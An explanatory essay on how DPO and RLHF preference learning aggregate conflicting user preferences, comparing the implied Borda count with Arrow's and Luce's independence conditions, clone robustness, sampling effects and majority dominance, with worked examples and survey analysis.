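Stability under addition instead concerns the set of options. It requires that adding a new response to the data not change the order of those already there. The original example violates this requirement directly. People often confuse it with Arrow's condition. A natural way to connect the two is to treat a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last, as the economist Eric Maskin does in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024).

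Arrow's condition is still logically separate from the requirement that adding a response never reverses the order of two others. Suppose Ann's ranking decides whenever there are two responses and Bob's decides whenever there are three. This rule satisfies Arrow's condition for any fixed set of responses, but adding a third can reverse the first two. Conversely, suppose every response is scored against the same fixed panel of opponents. Adding a response then can't change the order of the others, but a change of opinion about a member of the panel can.

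*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the requirement that the probabilities of choosing two options have the same ratio in every set that contains both. The paper illustrates this with a model that guesses people's favourite pet. Given "dog" and "cat", half the people choose each. If "feline" is added and all three have equal rewards, Luce's rule gives each a third. But dog lovers have no reason to switch when a synonym for "cat" appears, so one would expect "dog" to keep its half and "cat" and "feline" to get a quarter each.

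A trained DPO policy obeys Luce's rule because its implicit rewards are fixed numbers. Under these rewards, the predicted odds that users choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ are $e^{0.32}$, or 1.38 to 1, whatever other responses are available. The policy itself produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ at odds of 24 to 1, and these odds stay the same if a filter blocks $y_3$ and rescales the remaining probabilities. But removing $y_3$ from the *training data* and fitting again changes the rewards, and the odds become 0.92 to 1. Luce's rule allows this because it constrains only how a fitted model uses its rewards, not how the rewards depend on the data.

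### Choosing from more than two responses

Xu and colleagues worry about Luce's rule because some developers ask annotators to pick the best of several responses, and the natural extension of DPO's loss to such choices assumes the rule. Suppose 60% of users want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and every query shows two answers of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind. The two popular answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the less popular one gets 40%. The fitted reward therefore favours the less popular answer by $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29, whereas ordinary pairwise comparisons give the correct order.

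The bias grows as the drafts improve. Xu and colleagues derive the minimum share of users that the majority must make up to avoid this failure. If 80% of the drafts suit the majority and each query shows four drafts, that minimum is about 66%.

They also tested the effect on a reward model they built from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote fuller ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to favour informativeness 70% of the time and brevity 30% of the time. When each query contained one answer from each model, the reward model learned to score GPT-4's answers higher. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it scored GPT-3.5's higher, although the simulated annotators still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. This matches the arithmetic,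 since 70% split among three GPT-4 answers is about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. A test with one prompt and simulated annotators can't show how common the problem is.

Xu and colleagues find failures of DPO only when queries contain more than two responses, which seems to contradict the example of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The results differ because Xu and colleagues assume that each user cares only about which of two categories a response belongs to, so a third response always ties with the others in its category. With a 60–40 split, the popular category's Borda score is then 0.1 higher whatever the sampling distribution. Shirali and colleagues let users have a middle option, which is enough to make DPO fail on pairs too.

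In this example, asking users to pick the best of the three responses would have kept $y_2$ in front. If each type of user follows Luce's rule, 50.2% of users pick $y_2$, 48.9% pick $y_1$ and 0.9% pick $y_3$. However, neither this format nor pairwise comparison is reliable in general.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem limits what a different loss function could achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions for a rule that combines individual rankings. The rule must handle any coherent rankings, respect unanimous preferences, not let one person's preferences always prevail, and satisfy Arrow's version of IIA. Except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between two options, no rule meets all four. The Borda count meets the first three, so it must violate IIA.

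Average reward escapes the theorem because it uses the sizes of people's rewards, which rankings leave out.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the results can form a cycle, which gives no ranking. The Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, always gives a ranking (possibly with ties) but breaks IIA again. Suppose A beats B by majority, and then C and D are added, each of which beats A and loses to B. B now has two wins and A has one, so B ranks above A. *Differential Voting* acknowledges that its Soft Copeland loss also breaks IIA.

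*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes replacing the single ranking with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average when each pair of responses is scored by the majority's margin. In the paper's simulation of the red, blue and green example, the RLHF-trained policy gave red almost no probability when the only options were red and blue, but nearly all of it when green was added. The maximal lottery chose blue almost every time in both cases.

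The paper takes this to show that maximal lotteries satisfy IIA. That claim is too strong if IIA means stability when a response is added. If A beats B, the lottery over those two always picks A. If we add a response C that beats A and loses to B, with equal margins in all three pairs, the lottery picks each response with probability one third, so B's chance rises from zero to one third. The simulation shows stability only in a case where one response beats all the others.

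The Borda count does satisfy a weaker condition. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) calls it Independence of Irrelevant Defeats and traces it to a 1980 paper by Rubinstein on the Copeland rule. The ranking of two options may depend on how each of them does against a third, but not on how a third does against a fourth. A Borda score includes only a response's own comparisons, so in the idealised case users' opinions of $y_3$ against some $y_4$ can't affect how DPO orders $y_1$ and $y_2$. (They can still affect the size of the gap.)

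### The case for counting third options

Maskin thinks Arrow's condition is too strong, though he accepts its usual justification, which is to prevent spoilers. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. If each voter votes only for their favourite, Trump wins because Rubio takes votes from Kasich, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump.

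But the condition also forbids a rule from using evidence about how strongly people feel. Maskin shows this with two elections in which the voters' views of x and y are identical.

| | 45% of voters | 55% of voters | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First election | x, z, y | y, x, z | x, y, z |
| Second election | x, y, z | y, x, z | y, x, z |

Nobody ranks z first in either election. The smaller group puts z between x and y only in the first election, which suggests that the group sees a large gap between them. The ballots in the first election have the same pattern as those in the DPO example, with x, y and z in the places of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$.

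Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three options, so that any assignment of a person's utilities to x, y and z is as likely as any other. Maskin calls this exchangeability, and proves that the expected utility gap between x and y is then larger if z lies between them than if it doesn't. *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (Maskin 2022), an earlier draft, makes the same point with independent draws from one distribution. If the draws are uniform between 0 and 1, for instance, the expected gap is ½ when z lies between x and y and ¼ when it doesn't.

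Maskin therefore replaces Arrow's condition with a modified IIA, which requires the social ranking of x and y to stay the same if each person still ranks them the same way *and* still places the same number of options between them. This rules out spoilers like Rubio, whom no voter in that group places between the other two. The Borda count is provably the only rule that satisfies modified IIA while also handling all possible rankings, treating voters equally and options equally, responding positively to support, and meeting two mild technical conditions (continuity and a form of consistency between subgroups).

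On this view, DPO used the comparisons with $y_3$ as evidence of how strongly users prefer one response to another. Bradley–Terry labels supply that evidence in graded form. Among type A users, $y_1$'s win rate against $y_3$ is 71 points higher than $y_2$'s, because $y_3$ lies between them. Type B users favour $y_2$ by only 27 points. Averaged over the two types, $y_1$ has a 22-point advantage, which easily outweighs its 0.4-point deficit in the direct comparison with $y_2$.

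Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, measured whether such evidence helps. They used each rule to choose between two options and divided the total utility of the better option by that of the chosen option, so a perfect score is 1. They simulated groups of 30 voters with up to 15 options, using random utilities, random positions on a plane and real ratings of bars. For the positions on a plane, they compared total distances instead of utilities. In all three settings, the Borda count did better than a majority vote between the two options, and its advantage grew as they added options. Copeland also improved, while counting only first choices did worse than majority voting.

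The gains were modest because majority voting was already close to 1. In one case, where voters and options lay at random points on a line, the Borda count did worse on average than majority voting.

### When developers choose the third option

In the example of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, type B cares more about the difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$, with a gap of 6 to type A's 5. The position of $y_3$ suggests the opposite, so the inference about intensity is wrong here. One misleading case doesn't refute Maskin, whose claim is about averages, but the outcome here depends on which third response the developers happened to add.

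Suppose the added response instead had rewards of 0 for type A and 4 for type B. Its average reward is also 2, but type B now ranks it between the other two. The Borda scores become 0.54 for $y_1$ and 0.62 for $y_2$, nearly the reverse of the earlier ones. A developer who knew the users well enough could obtain either order without changing any labels for the original pair.

The defence therefore depends on how the third options get into the data. If developers draw every response independently from the reference policy, exchangeability holds by construction, so before anyone reads the texts, each is equally likely to be a given user's favourite. The same is true of the simulations by Delemazure and colleagues, who chose all their options at random. If developers add a stock refusal, a hand-written answer or a draft from a weaker model, they know something about that response in advance,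 and its position may reflect their choice more than users' feelings. Maskin replies that when a rule is adopted before anyone knows what the options will be, the asymmetries are equally likely to favour either side. That reply doesn't cover someone who picks a third response after seeing the first two.

Even with random draws, we can infer only that a person probably cares more about a pair of options when a third falls between them, not that one person cares more than another about everything. The Borda count nevertheless sets a fixed rate for weighing one person's preferences against another's. As Maskin notes, one voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who rank y one place above x.

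Delemazure and colleagues also calculated how much the choice of third options can matter in the worst case. They placed voters and options on a line and measured how poorly an option suits a voter by the distance between them. The ratios below compare the voters' total distance from the option a rule picks with their total distance from the better option.

| Total number of options | Majority vote on the pair | Borda, helpful third options | Borda, harmful third options |
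|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.22 | 19 |
| $m$ | 3 | $(m+1)/(m-1)$ | $2m-1$ |

Third options help when they are spread evenly between the two being compared, because the number a voter ranks between those two then reflects how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. In the harmful arrangement, there are ten options including x and y, and the other eight sit right beside x. Nine voters are close by and strongly prefer x to y, but they rank y last and x just above it, so each gives x a lead of only one point. A tenth voter, almost halfway between x and y, slightly prefers y and ranks all eight extra options between the two. This gives y a lead of nine points, which cancels the strong preferences of the other nine voters. Delemazure and colleagues conclude that if an adversary chooses the extra options, one had "better stick to IIA".

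These voters always choose the nearer option, whereas Bradley–Terry users choose almost at random when the difference in reward is small. This limits how much a third response can amplify a mild preference. If a user's rewards for two responses differ by 0.5, one extra response can widen the gap between their win rates by at most about 12 percentage points, and only if its reward is midway between theirs. But several extra responses can together reverse a ranking. Suppose half the users strongly prefer $y_1$ and the other half prefer $y_2$ by 0.5. Seven extra responses are enough for DPO to rank $y_2$ first if the users who prefer $y_2$ place them midway between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the others place them far below both.

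## Survey rankings that change with the options compared

Developers can reverse the ranking of two responses without adding a new one, by changing how often annotators see the responses already in the data. This is possible because a response's Borda score is its average win rate against other responses, weighted by how often each is sampled as its opponent.

### A threshold in the sampling distribution

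Shirali and colleagues show this by reusing the two user types from the example of the added response, with the same rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both types now give $y_3$ a reward of 4 instead of 2.

| Reward | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Developers draw $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often. DPO ranks $y_2$ first, as average reward does, when $y_3$ makes up 2% of the draws, but it ranks $y_1$ first when $y_3$ makes up 4%.

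To find where the order switches, write the difference between the two Borda scores as an average over opponents:

$$B(y_1) - B(y_2) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y_1 \succ z) - P(y_2 \succ z)\big]$$

In the direct comparison, users still choose $y_1$ 49.8% of the time. Since a draw of the response itself counts as half a win, $y_1$ trails by 0.21 percentage points whether the opponent is $y_1$ or $y_2$. Against $y_3$, however, $y_1$ wins 57.5% of the time and $y_2$ only 52.0%, a lead of 5.45 points. If $q$ is the share of $y_3$, then

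$$B(y_1) - B(y_2) \approx -0.0021\,(1-q) + 0.0545\,q$$

which is zero at $q \approx 0.037$.

$y_1$ does better than $y_2$ against $y_3$ because the gap between their win rates is larger for type A than for type B. Type A chooses $y_1$ over $y_3$ 88% of the time and $y_2$ over $y_3$ 5% of the time, a gap of 83 points in favour of $y_1$. Type B's gap is 72 points in favour of $y_2$. It is smaller because type B likes $y_3$ only one unit more than $y_1$, and so still chooses $y_1$ over $y_3$ 27% of the time.

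The table shows what this does to the trained policy if β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability.

| Share of $y_3$ | Borda score of $y_1$ | Borda score of $y_2$ | Odds of $y_1$ to $y_2$ after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | 0.96 to 1 |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 33% | 0.524 | 0.507 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.567 | 0.518 | 7.2 to 1 |

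The ranking reverses between 2% and 4%, but this barely changes the model's output. Larger changes in sampling have a larger effect. In every row, the best policy for average reward would make $y_2$ about 148 times as likely as $y_1$.

### Why more data does not help

Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't stop the ranking from depending on which responses are compared. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a response's observed win rate approaches a limit as labels accumulate. The guarantee depends on the number of labels times the share of the rarest response. The sampling distribution determines the limit, so more labels only bring the estimate closer to it.

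In the example, the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would reach twice its standard error after about two million comparisons at a 2% share, or about 11,000 with equal shares. Beyond that point, extra labels only make DPO more consistently produce an order that contradicts average reward.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that when every response has some chance of being sampled, DPO reaches the same solution under all sampling distributions if and only if the pooled preferences follow a single Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the sampling distribution determines which of many possible Bradley–Terry approximations DPO learns, and that approximation favours the most common pairs.

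That result concerns the exact policy, but the order of two responses can stay the same even when the policy changes. By the formula above, if one response has a higher win rate than another against every opponent, no sampling distribution can reverse their order. The order can reverse only if the first response has a higher win rate than the second against some opponents and a lower one against others, as happens here with $y_3$.

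### Noisier choices can also reverse the order

DPO's ranking of the same three responses depends on how reliably people choose. Shirali and colleagues draw all three responses equally often and keep every user's rewards fixed, so the average rewards don't change. They then double the "temperature" of users' choices, which halves everyone's choice precision λ from 1 to ½. The Borda score of $y_1$ falls from 0.524 to 0.513 while that of $y_2$ rises from 0.507 to 0.523, so DPO now ranks $y_2$ first instead of $y_1$. The switch happens at a precision of about 0.63.

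In this case, noise restores the right order. When λ is small, choices stay on the nearly straight part of the sigmoid, so a response's win rate rises almost in proportion to the average gap in utility. The Borda order then matches the average-reward order for any sampling distribution. However, all the win rates are close to 50%, so telling them apart takes many more labels. The argument also depends on everyone being equally noisy.

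At the other extreme, if users always choose the response they like better, each of the three comparisons splits evenly between the types, and all three responses tie. Training annotators to label more consistently may therefore change DPO's ranking even though their preferences stay the same.

### The Pew surveys

Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to find out how often sampling could matter with real opinions. They treated each question as a prompt, its answer options as responses and the respondents' party leanings as user types.

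Pew's respondents pick one option from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the researchers had to infer the pairwise choices. They assumed that each group follows Luce's rule, under which an option's share of the group's answers is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The reward is then the logarithm of the share, up to a constant. If 40% of a group pick one option and 10% pick another, the reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39, and the model predicts that a member of the group would choose the first over the second 80% of the time. Averaging these predictions over the groups gives pooled win rates, which determine the Borda scores for any sampling distribution.

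In one survey question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a vehicle. Of these, 45% leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic, and 7% had no leaning or declined to give one. When all options are equally likely to be sampled, the Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although every group ranks it second or third. Average reward ranks "not at all likely" first, which Republicans rank first and those without a leaning rank second. A modest change in the sampling distribution, to a total variation distance of 0.2 from uniform, changes the Borda winner.

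Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, which equals the total share that has to move between options to turn one set into the other. With five options at 20% each, a distance of 0.2 could mean that one option rises to 40% while each of the others falls to 15%.

The researchers then examined 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, leaving out questions with fewer than three options. For each pair of options, they solved a linear program to find the distribution closest to equal shares that would reverse the pair's order while giving every option at least a tiny share.

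| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Examined | 1,519 |
| Ranking can change | 306 (20%) |
| Top option changes | 136 (9%) |

In half of the 306 changeable questions, a distance of less than 0.23 from equal shares was enough to reverse a pair. The invented example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ needs a distance of about 0.30, so by this measure its ranking is harder to change than that of the typical changeable question. For the remaining 80% of questions, resampling can't reverse any pair.

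These Borda rankings of survey options are calculated, and nobody trained a model on them. A person who ticks "not at all likely" is describing a plan, not choosing which of two texts a chatbot should write. The inference from shares to rewards also treats all members of a party group as choosing at random with the same probabilities. If members of the same party hold firm and opposite views, the true pairwise choices differ from the inferred ones, and the figure of 20% could be too low or too high.

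Shirali and colleagues picked the vehicle question as an illustration, and they report that the Borda and average-reward rankings agree on most questions. They suggest this is because the party groups often gave similar answers. Dividing respondents by age or religion instead might produce more disagreement on some topics and less on others.

A distance of 0.23 is smaller than it may sound, because language models don't usually start from equal shares. A model that gives one of five possible answers 70% of the time is already at a distance of 0.5 from equal shares. Developers who replace it with a model that varies its answers more can easily shift the sampling distribution by more than 0.23 without intending to.

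### Paraphrases as extra votes

Most developers let the model's output determine the sampling distribution rather than setting it by hand. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's probability often concentrates on a few kinds of answer, each of which appears in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the drafts as on what people want.

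If all responses in a list are equally likely to be drawn, adding an exact copy of one has the same effect as drawing it more often. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses this to show that standard reward learning is sensitive to duplicates. Its example has three user types with Bradley–Terry rewards of log 100, log 10 and log 1 (4.6, 2.3 and 0).

| | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) | Average reward | Borda score | Borda score with $c$ copied |
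|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.53 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| $b$ | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.30 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| $c$ | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.07 | 0.470 | 0.478 |

At first $a$ ranks first and $c$ ranks last, but adding a copy of $c$ moves $b$ into first place. This happens because $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time while $a$ beats it only 45% of the time, so more comparisons with $c$ favour $b$ over $a$. The copy raises the share of $c$ from a third to a half, and $b$ overtakes $a$ when that share reaches about 42%.

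If developers draw responses from the reference policy, the ranking depends on which answers the model generated often before preference training. Two developers who ask the same people the same question could get different winners because their models paraphrase different answers. This counts against the argument that duplicates carry information and that an answer the model generates often should therefore be a common opponent.

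### Robustness to approximate clones

The Borda count lacks a property called independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. A voting rule has this property if the outcome doesn't change when near-identical candidates enter. Tideman defines a set of candidates as clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between any two of them.

Procaccia and colleagues adapt this requirement from voting to reward learning. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text so that similar texts are usually close together. Under their version, robustness to approximate clones, a new response that is close enough to an existing one must receive almost the same reward, and no other reward may change by more than a small amount. This is stricter than the voting version, which protects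 only the winner. It applies when the data match the population's true pairwise percentages, because with fewer labels, even comparisons involving a duplicate provide new evidence.

Merging exact copies before training is easy. Near-copies are harder, since any cutoff for merging counts two responses once if they are just inside it and twice if they are just outside. Procaccia and colleagues therefore keep all the responses and give each a weight $w(y)$, which is the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. Responses in crowded regions share the space around them and so have small weights. The weighted loss is

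$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

plus a penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a minimum exists.

In the paper's example, the only responses in the data are three corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a new response at (0.9, 1), close to (1,1), gives the new response a weight of 0.395 and reduces the weight of (1,1) to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 that (1,1) had alone, and it gets closer as the new response moves towards that corner. The uneven split between the two does no harm because users feel almost the same about both.

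Minimising this loss ranks responses by their weighted win rate, $\sum_z w(z)\,P(y \succ z)$. So the method is still a Borda count, with $w$ in place of the sampling distribution. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ occupy equal regions, then $c$ and its copy share a weight of one third, and $a$ wins again.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones if no annotator's reward changes faster than some fixed multiple of the distance between responses. Adding an approximate clone then moves the rewards by at most an amount proportional to the square root of its distance from the original. The proof relies mainly on the fact that adding an exact copy changes nothing, because the copy shares the original's weight. An approximate clone differs from an exact copy only in its small effects on the regions and the win rates.

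Their theorem covers separately trained reward models. Multiplying DPO's loss by the same weights should affect the ranking similarly, because the proof of the Borda result works for any distribution over opponents. They did not test this.

A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. In the example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, equal weights put $y_1$ first, although $y_2$ has the higher average reward. Sampling with only 2% $y_3$ produced the better order, and reweighting would have undone it.

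### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate the annotators who compared them. The population had the same structure as the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$. In it, 40% really liked romance and were very uninterested in food, 30% really liked food and were very uninterested in art, and 30% really liked art and were very uninterested in romance. Each group was mildly interested in the remaining topic.

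Both datasets had 1,000 comparisons. The first used these three topics, and the second added "restaurants", which doubled the number of ways to write about food. The researchers trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results of 20 runs. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted method, each of the three topics had about the same average on both datasets, and romance stayed first.

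The result agrees with the theory, even though each description appeared in only one comparison and the theory assumes many comparisons of every pair. It can't show how often the problem arises in practice. Procaccia and colleagues told the model which topic to write about, and they point out that answers to the plain prompt might not divide so sharply into topics. They also simulated the annotators and chose their tastes to form a cycle.

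### Deciding which responses are similar

The weights depend on a chosen measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for a particular embedding, distance and space of possible responses. In the Paris experiment, the space was a unit cube of embedding vectors. Much of that cube may not correspond to any sensible answer, so Procaccia and colleagues repeated the test using only vectors near the observed ones and found that romance still ranked first.

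Embeddings can make responses look more or less similar than they are. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may lie close together even though one is dangerous. The weighted method can still give them different rewards, because the weights affect only how much each response counts as an opponent. But both will count for less than they should, and the guarantee is weak when people's rewards change so sharply over a short distance. A short answer and a long one that make the same point may lie far apart, and the method then counts them as two separate opponents.

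Other weightings are possible. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out three requirements for any such scheme: symmetry, continuity and the sharing of weight among clones. It also gives a general method for constructing weights that meet them in Euclidean spaces. The same problem arises when researchers combine many overlapping tests into one benchmark score. Different weights amount to different sampling distributions, so two schemes that both handle clones properly could still rank the same responses differently.

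Another option is to change the voting rule, but the maximal lottery, which chooses a probability distribution over responses, solves only part of the problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, it is unaffected by exact copies of a response but can be changed by approximate clones, however close they are. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the lottery gives $c$ a probability of about 42%. If developers add a version of $c$ that does equally well against $a$ and $b$ but that 51% of users prefer to the original, the lottery gives the new version the entire 42% and the original nothing. Users would notice only a change of wording, since the total for the two versions stays the same, but the lottery would still fail a requirement to treat near-identical responses alike.

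## A mild majority outvotes a strongly opposed minority

DPO's ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when there are only two responses and developers sample them equally often. This can happen when one user type is much larger than the other. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users are type A and slightly prefer $y_2$, while the other 10% are type B and find $y_2$ offensive.

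| Reward | Type A (90%) | Type B (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |

Average reward puts $y_1$ first, since $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.1$. The pooled labels favour $y_2$:

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = 0.9\,\sigma(0.5) + 0.1\,\sigma(-10.5) \approx 0.9 \times 0.622 + 0.1 \times 0.00003 \approx 0.560$$

Counting a draw of the response itself as half a win, the Borda scores are

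$$B(y_2) = \frac{0.5 + 0.560}{2} \approx 0.53, \qquad B(y_1) = \frac{0.5 + 0.440}{2} \approx 0.47$$

so DPO ranks $y_2$ first.

### Why stronger dislike changes nothing

A type B user chooses $y_2$ about once in 36,000 comparisons, so disliking it even more would barely change the labels. The table shows the effect of changing only type B's rating of $y_2$.

| Type B's reward for $y_2$ | Average reward of $y_2$ | Pooled labels that favour $y_2$ |
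|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (indifferent) | 0.95 | 61.0% |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 58.7% |
| −2.5 | 0.65 | 56.5% |
| −4 | 0.5 | 56.1% |
| −10 | −0.1 | 56.0% |
| −1,000 | −99.1 | 56.0% |

$y_1$ has the higher average reward once type B's rating falls below −4. The share of labels favouring the other response barely changes at that point and never falls below 56%.

A type A user chooses $y_2$ 62% of the time and $y_1$ 38% of the time, a net lead for $y_2$ of about a quarter of a vote, so it takes about four type A users to cancel one type B user, who always chooses $y_1$. There are nine type A users for every type B user, so $y_2$ wins easily. If type B made up 20% of the population, there would be only four type A users for every type B user, and $y_1$ would narrowly win.

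The exact threshold depends on how strongly the majority feels. Suppose type A prefers $y_2$ by $g$ and type B, with share $m$, never chooses it. The pooled preference for $y_2$ is then $(1-m)\,\sigma(g)$, which exceeds one half whenever

$$m < \frac{1 - e^{-g}}{2}$$

For $g = 0.5$, this threshold is 19.7%. If the minority's share is below it, the majority's preference decides the ranking however strongly the minority objects, which is called majority dominance. The threshold falls to about 5% if the majority prefers $y_2$ by only 0.1, and rises to 43% if it prefers $y_2$ by 2. DPO therefore takes some account of the intensity of preferences, but mostly the majority's. When the majority hardly cares, its members choose almost at random and a small minority can outvote them.

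### More responses can help the minority

This example seems to contradict the view of Halpern and colleagues that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. Here it selects the polarising response because, with only two responses, type B can rank $y_2$ no more than one place below $y_1$.

Suppose developers add responses that everyone rates at −5. Type A prefers either original response to these. Type B prefers $y_1$ to them but prefers them to $y_2$, so each added response creates another comparison in which type B votes against $y_2$. If all responses are equally common, $y_2$ still leads by 0.8 percentage points after one is added, but $y_1$ leads by 1.9 points after two are added.

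Halpern and colleagues' description therefore fits best when the data contain many responses that the minority would accept in place of the offensive one. If developers compare only a few polished drafts, the minority may have no such way to show how strongly it objects.

### When users choose without noise

The 20% threshold exists because type A users often choose the response they like less. If everyone always chose their favourite, 90% of the labels would favour $y_2$, and a 51% majority would be enough to put it first.

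*Distributional Preference Learning* models users this way. In its example of a college-admissions chatbot, 80% of users might be high-income students who slightly prefer to read about something other than Pell Grants. If all users chose without noise, the labels would go against the grants by 80 to 20. If the high-income students instead followed the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.5, and low-income students always chose the information they need, only 49.8% of the labels would favour the other content, so the low-income students would narrowly win.

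Noisy choices protect a strongly opposed minority because they weaken mild preferences much more than strong ones. The calculations above set everyone's choice precision λ to 1. In the 90–10 example, $y_1$ would rank first if λ fell below about 0.44.

### How β magnifies a 56% preference

DPO fits a small reward gap to a 56% preference, $\log(0.560/0.440) \approx 0.24$. Its effect on the model's output depends on β. The table assumes a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability.

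| β | Share of $y_2$ after DPO | Share of $y_2$ under the best policy for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 99% | under 0.001% |

Of the labels, 44% favour $y_1$. The model outputs $y_1$ at the same rate when β = 1, but only 8% of the time when β = 0.1. Compared with the reference policy, type A's expected reward rises by 0.2 and type B's falls by 4.4.

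A reference policy that rarely produces the offensive response limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the reference policy produces $y_2$ 1% of the time, DPO with β = 0.1 raises that to about 10%.

Aggregating labels before training strengthens this effect. If three random users label each pair and developers keep only the majority's choice, the share of labels for $y_2$ rises from 56% to 59%. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the model then produces $y_2$ 97% of the time.

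### When it is defensible to defer to the majority

In many disputes, the majority's choice also has the higher average reward. A 10% minority can change which response has the higher average only if its members' preference is more than nine times as strong as the majority's. That seems unlikely when people disagree about whether an answer should use bullet points, but quite possible when the minority finds the majority's choice degrading.

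Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that preference learning ranks responses by average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, given a mild technical requirement. The 90–10 example fails this condition because users agree about $y_1$, while the two types' rewards for $y_2$ differ by 11 units. A response that divides people much more than its competitors is a warning sign that the majority's choice may not have the highest average utility.

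One reason to defer to the majority, even when the average preference points the other way, is that averaging can let a very small group veto a response. One user in a thousand could block $y_2$ by disliking it by 500 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Claims of such strong preferences are also hard to verify. Even if developers knew every annotator's type, they could hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from one of 20, since both produce nearly unanimous choices.

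In the 90–10 example, however, they would not need the exact size. If one person's units of reward are comparable with another's, average reward favours $y_1$ as long as type B users choose $y_2$ in fewer than about 1 in 91 comparisons. Around 270 labels from type B users, all for $y_1$, would establish this with 95% confidence.

Another reason for caution is that if developers asked people how strongly they felt and averaged the answers, anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. In a vote between two responses, people cannot gain by misreporting their views, so they do best by choosing the response they prefer. This advantage largely disappears when there are more responses. The Borda count can then reward people who misreport their rankings, for instance by placing a favourite's main rival last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference learning has the same weakness.

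Following the majority can leave every user worse off here, despite the common defence of majority rule that everybody is sometimes in the majority. Suppose there are ten prompts like this one and each user is in the minority on exactly one of them. Following the majority every time gives each user a gain of 0.5 on nine prompts and a loss of 10.5 on the tenth, a net loss of 6. If the same people are in the minority every time, the majority gains a little on every prompt and the minority bears all the loss.

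Deferring to the majority is reasonable for matters of taste, where users have similar stakes and a wrong guess does little harm. It is much harder to justify for responses that a particular group finds harmful. The pooled labels don't show which case applies, so developers have to use other information to decide.

### An experiment with mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but isn't available to the model, such as the annotator's identity or the standard the annotator was asked to apply. In 2023, they tested the second of these with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half.

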